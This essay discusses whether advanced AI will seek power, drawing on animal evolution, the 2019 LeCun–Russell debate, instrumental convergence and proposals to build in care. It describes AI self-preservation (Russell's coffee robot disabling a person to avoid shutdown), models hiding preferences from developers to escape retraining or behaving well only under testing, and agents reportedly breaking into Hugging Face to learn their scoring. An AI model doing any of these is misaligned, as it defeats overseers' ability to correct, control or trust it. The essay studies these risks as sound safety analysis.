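In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that AI has no reason to want power over people:

1. Animals want to survive, and some want to dominate, because natural selection favoured those that did.
2. Intelligence is a means of reaching goals and does not supply them.
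3. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection.
4. An AI system will therefore not try to dominate people unless someone gives it that goal.

LeCun and Zador's animal evidence is about dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Males live in looser groups and often fight for rank, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females do not seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over them. Males and females of one species presumably don't differ much in intelligence, so something else must determine how much an animal cares about rank. LeCun and Zador suggest testosterone. Chickens also support their second premise, because they are not known for their intelligence but still form hierarchies, which is where the term "pecking order" comes from.

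The animal evidence therefore counts against the idea that intelligence brings a love of dominance. But a system can seek power without valuing it for its own sake. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep itself running, since it can't reach the goal if someone switches it off. Self-preservation would then be an instrumental goal, one the system pursues because it helps it reach another goal.

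After LeCun shared the article online, he and Zador argued about this with several other researchers, in an exchange reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. Suppose the reward is 1, and a person nearby will switch the robot off on the way with probability p. The robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it carries on, and 1 if it first presses a button that disables the person. Pressing the button is better whenever p is above 0, even if the robot has no fear of death or desire for power.

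Zador objected that people would retaliate. If pressing the button leads people to stop the robot with probability q, the robot's expected reward is 1 − q, so pressing is worthwhile only if q is smaller than p. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.3, the robot leaves the person alone. Russell replied that changing the problem doesn't refute his claim about the original one. Zador's point still matters for real robots, but q depends partly on how good the robot is at avoiding retaliation, so a more capable robot with the same goal might press the button.

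LeCun's main reply was that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective, which he compared to building a car without brakes. In the coffee example, a penalty larger than p for harming the person would protect them. But the robot could still get the full reward of 1 by locking the person out of the room, which would prevent them from switching it off without harming them. Zador had suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a forcefield around its switch instead of killing people. Russell answered that he wanted to prevent that too.

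The debaters also disagreed about what a real case showed. LeCun cited Facebook's decision, several years earlier, to stop maximising clicks as an example of people correcting a bad objective. Russell took the same case as proof that competent people do put the wrong objective into a powerful system. Both readings are fair, but people can correct an objective only if they can still change the system after the problem appears, and a capable system might have a reason to prevent that. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, thought the main disagreement was over whether people can make an AI's values match their own. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success and Russell would not.

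LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in drives, because otherwise orangutans would try to dominate one another. But orangutans are a poor test of this claim. They live alone and eat mostly fruit, so they have little to gain from dominating one another, and even a perfectly calculating orangutan would not try.

A more relevant case is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how their test was scored, which looks much more like an instrumental goal than a drive to dominate.

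The third premise also leaves out a possible source of motives. Unlike language models, people evolved, and the models learn from people's writing. That writing is full of characters who want to survive and rule, and fine-tuning on insecure code was enough to make one model generate the claim that AI should enslave humans. A network may therefore learn to act as if it had a survival instinct, even though LeCun and Zador are right that it does not inherit one as a chick does.

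### Breeding AI

Natural selection might also act on AI systems directly. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich respond to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that competition between companies and countries will produce selfish AI. Hendrycks used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive or reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems differ from one another, some succeed where others fail, and developers reuse features of the successful ones in the next generation. Because natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, Hendrycks expected it to produce selfish AI too.

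Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders chose which dogs reproduced, often favouring obedient dogs and killing aggressive ones, and this mostly produced the opposite of selfishness. Selective breeding also made Belyaev's foxes friendly. AI is domesticated in the sense that developers currently control which systems get built, copied and released. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models in the wild.

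AI development differs from typical natural selection in two other ways that make it harder for selfish traits to build up gradually down a line of descent. Companies borrow ideas from their competitors, whereas most animals inherit traits only from their parents. Engineers can also redesign a system from scratch, while evolution mostly works through small changes.

Boudry and Friederich emphasise that domestication does not necessarily produce safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. But commercial competition need not make products dangerous. Airlines, for example, compete partly on safety, and flying has become much safer. However, an airline's customers can see when a plane crashes, while the users of an AI system can't easily see what it is trying to do.

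The main weakness in the comparison with breeding is that an AI system, unlike a fox, might know what it is being selected for. Suppose that of 100 candidate systems, 80 behave well, 10 misbehave openly, and 10 misbehave only when they judge that nobody is checking. A test that removes the open offenders leaves 90 systems, and the only ones that still misbehave are the 10 that do so covertly.

Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would hide its motives to survive selection only if it was already selfish, so the argument assumes its conclusion. This is right if the argument is about how selfishness first evolves. But a system doesn't have to be selfish to have a reason to deceive its developers. If it wants to fetch coffee and expects them to retrain it to fetch tea, hiding its preference helps it fetch coffee. This is the instrumental argument again, which Boudry and Friederich deliberately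 leave aside.

They do agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that "go feral" and copy themselves without human control, an exception much like Heylighen's. Even then, very intelligent systems might plan their own successors instead of leaving the outcome to blind selection, and those plans would depend on the goals the systems already had.

### Convergence as a guide to selection pressures

Some AI safety researchers look to convergent evolution for clues about advanced AI. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to move quickly through water, even though a dolphin's ancestors walked on land. Comparing the two could teach someone something about how water flows. Similarly, if intelligent animals evolved the same trait separately, the pressure that produced it might be general enough to act on AI too.

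This reasoning works only if the trait evolved separately in each lineage. Many of the motives that crows and apes share did not evolve separately, or have not yet been shown to. Even if a motive did, the evolutionary pressure that produced it may not apply to a network.

| Motive | Separate origins? | Likely pressure | Would a network face it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger and thirst | Not in birds and mammals | Staying alive | Not while people keep it running |
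| Attraction to novelty | Probably inherited by birds and mammals, uncertain in octopuses | Finding food and learning about the surroundings | Yes, if it has to find its own information |
| Wanting to know about a reward in advance | Unknown | Unclear | Unclear |
| Pair bonding | Yes, many times | Scattered mates or food, or young that need two parents | No |
| Consoling a partner | Probably, in part | Depending on lasting partners | Only if its training rewarded something similar |

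Pair bonding passes the test most clearly, but it is the motive least relevant to AI, since a network has no mate or young. Exploration is more relevant, but birds and mammals may well have inherited it from a common ancestor, in which case its presence in both groups is weak evidence that intelligence produces it.

Convergence also depends on what the lineages had to start with. Sharks and dolphins, which converged on a similar shape, both had backbones, while squid, which also swim fast, have a very different build. Every intelligent animal has a body that can be injured and ancestors that had to reproduce. A motive that evolved separately in ten such lineages might still depend on one of these two features, and a network has neither.

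The approach may work better for general properties, such as pursuing goals at all, or for ways of learning. Reward prediction errors appear in both artificial learners and dopamine neurons. The match is striking but not entirely independent, because computer scientists had drawn on psychologists' theories of animal learning. The formula also doesn't specify what counts as a reward, so a brain and a network could both learn from prediction errors and have completely different goals.

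### Lifetimes are a better guide than evolution

Many arguments that AI will be dangerous compare its training to human evolution. One prediction, the "sharp left turn", is that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable in many areas while the methods that kept them safe stop working. Its supporters point out that humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in very little evolutionary time, and that humans use contraception even though natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes.

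Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human progress accelerated for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. He estimates conservatively that a brain updates what it has learned twice a second, which comes to about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Evolution gets only one update in that time, by changing which genes are common. Most animals lose nearly everything they have learned when they die. Humans began to pass some of it on through culture, and even if only one part in 10,000 survived, that would still be

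1.2 billion ÷ 10,000 = 120,000

updates per generation, against evolution's one. Progress took off because culture stopped wasting most of what people learned. AI developers don't run billions of steps of learning and then delete the result before making a single change to the design, so they have no comparable waste to eliminate.

Pope also rejects the comparison with contraception. The CoinRun agents learned in one environment and then pursued the wrong goal in another. But people today learn from birth in the modern environment, so they are a new training run rather than agents trained in the ancestral environment and then moved. Natural selection also could not make early humans care about passing on genes as such, because none of them had the concept. It could only make them want simpler things, such as food and sex.

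This objection also weakens Turner's comparison between reward and natural selection, but not his conclusion, which the CoinRun experiments support directly. Evolution provides little evidence about how often a network will learn the wrong goal.

Pope thinks that learning within a lifetime is a much better guide to the goals of AI than evolution, because both brains and networks learn by adjusting a very large number of connections in response to experience. He does not claim that it tells us a great deal. What an animal learns to want also depends on the drives it was born with. Wolf puppies that had more contact with people than dog puppies did were still less attracted to people than the dogs were. A network trained on human conversation might likewise learn a great deal about people without coming to like them.

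The most useful animal evidence for predicting a network's goals often comes from changes in an individual's circumstances or brain, as with the captive orangutans and the altered meadow voles. The corresponding factors to study in a network are its data, its rewards and how it learns.

Pope similarly thinks that current models get their values much more from data than from architecture. He therefore predicts that training methods which make AI behave well will keep working when developers change a model's architecture, but he considers it riskier to let AI systems refine their own training data. He recommends testing the prediction by combining particular safety methods with particular capability advances.

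### Building in benign motives

If intelligence doesn't bring kindness with it, developers might have to build it into AI systems. Several proposals for doing this are based on the motives that animals have.

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, divide human values into three parts: values that people share with other mammals, human cognition, and thousands of years of culture. For the first part they use Panksepp's seven emotional systems. They propose mammalian values as the starting point for an AI that learns what people value by watching them. With a better starting point, the AI should need fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes.

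One of their examples is a household robot that recognises the family cat as nutritious and might cook it before learning that the family loves it. Suppose the odds the robot gives to the cat being a companion triple each time it sees someone stroke the cat. If it starts with even odds, it needs five such observations to be at least 99 per cent sure, since four give odds of only 81 to 1 and it needs 99 to 1. If it has already learned that mammals form attachments, and so starts at 20 to 1, it needs only two.

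But knowing that people love their cats is different from loving cats. Sarma and Hay discuss both an AI's own initial goals and its initial assumptions about human values, and these call for different designs. For example, an AI should probably understand anger, but there seems to be little reason to give it Panksepp's RAGE system. Mammalian motives are also not especially benign. A male lion that takes over a pride often kills the cubs, and male elephants fight for rank.

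In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes considers a future AI that learns as he thinks the brain does, with a reward function in place of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Programmers could choose any reward function, and the wrong one would leave the AI indifferent to whether people lived or died. He argues that friendship and a sense of justice ultimately come from innate rewards, as hunger does. As evidence, he cites small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability. He also points out that if MuZero, a game-playing program, always received zero reward, it would act randomly forever and never begin to pursue justice.

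The MuZero example supports the claim that caring has to come from somewhere, but it doesn't show that the source has to be a reward function. Language models learn to write considerately by predicting human text, before developers reward them for anything. Byrnes accepts that learning by imitation makes today's models safer but thinks it also prevents them from working things out far beyond what humans already know. The rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games makes that limit harder to believe. He could answer that much of the rise may come from reinforcement learning, which would make his concerns about reward functions more relevant to language models too. He acknowledges that nobody yet knows what to put in the reward function.

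Developers could also copy the way evolution produced useful motives, rather than the motives themselves. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures with two neural networks, one that chose actions and one that evaluated how well things were going. The creatures' genes fixed the evaluation network, which trained the action network. A creature with a poor evaluation network got better at harmful things, such as approaching predators, and died. Over many generations, selection produced better evaluation networks.

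The simulation clearly models how an innate steering system can guide learning, and it suggests that developers might do better with many specific rewards than with one general reward. But evolution found its rewards by discarding an enormous number of failures. People could repeat that process with simulated creatures, but not with an AI so powerful that a single failure would be a catastrophe.

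The most famous proposal of this kind came from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that developers should give AI maternal instincts because, in his view, a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. Fei-Fei Li, another AI researcher, disagreed at the same conference and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. LeCun was more sympathetic and said he had long proposed something similar, with obedience and empathy built in as guardrails.

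Hinton is right to look for a motive that doesn't weaken as the gap in ability grows. A mother keeps feeding her baby even though it is far less able than she is. But maternal care in animals is selective. Hens reacted to distress in their own chicks but not in other adults, and the altered meadow voles became attached to partners but did not groom or retrieve pups more than before. An AI could likewise be strongly attached to one person and have no concern for anyone else.

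Maternal care can also attach to the wrong thing. A reed warbler will go on feeding a cuckoo chick that has pushed her own eggs out of the nest and grown several times her size, because the chick gives the signals that prompt her to feed it. If developers trained an AI to care about signs of human happiness, it might care about the signs more than the people. Even when a mother cares for her own baby, she decides what is good for it, which is the relationship Li wanted to avoid.

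None of these objections shows that building care into AI is a bad idea. It seems that developers would have to aim for care, whether through rewards, training text or a method nobody has tried yet. But they would need a more precise description of what to build than "maternal" or "mammalian".

### What capability alone can predict

Turner writes in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that the participants in the 2019 debate should have been arguing about two probabilities, given an environment and our beliefs about a system's objective. One is the probability that seeking power is the best strategy, and the other is the probability that the system will learn to seek it. These can differ because an AI might fail to learn the best strategy, or might learn to seek power when that isn't the best strategy. Russell's coffee robot example shows only that seeking power can be the best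 strategy for a harmless-looking goal.

Whether acquiring resources helps a system depends heavily on how long it pursues its goal. Suppose an agent can produce 1 unit a day, or spend its first 10 days acquiring resources and then produce 2 units a day. Over T days, it produces T units the first way and 2 × (T − 10) the second way, so acquiring resources helps only if T is more than 20. A system that has to finish in an hour has no reason to acquire them. LeCun made a related point when he said that a robot sent to fetch coffee loses its interest in survival once it has delivered the coffee.

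Byrnes likewise expects instrumental goals mainly in systems that care about the state of the world weeks or months ahead. He notes that not every motive leads to such goals, but he doubts that companies will avoid building systems with such long-range concerns, because an AI that doesn't want to get anything done is not very useful. This is a prediction about what companies will build, and it leaves open whether intelligence brings motivation with it.

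We can expect a system to protect itself and acquire resources if it pursues a long-term outcome, understands what could prevent that outcome, has some way to influence it, and no other preferences or risks outweigh the benefit. Greater capability helps with understanding and influence, and can reduce the risks, but it doesn't give the system a long-term goal. So even to predict this behavior, we need to know something about what the system wants, though much less than we would need to know to predict that it will be kind.

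Care, curiosity and attachment are harder to predict because each resembles something that a capable system might do for other reasons.

| What a capable system might do to reach a long-term goal | What its capability gives no reason to expect |
|---|---|
| Look for information while it is useful | Want information that can't help it |
| Cooperate with partners who are useful | Stay with a partner who is no longer useful |
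| Avoid harming people who could retaliate | Avoid harming people who couldn't |
| Keep itself running until it reaches its goal | Want to exist for its own sake |

The way day octopuses manage reef fish belongs in the left-hand column. To find out whether an AI has a motive in the right-hand column, researchers would have to make the behaviour no longer useful and see whether it continues, as in the kea experiment. This is harder with an AI that can recognise a test, because behaving well in the test may be useful to it.
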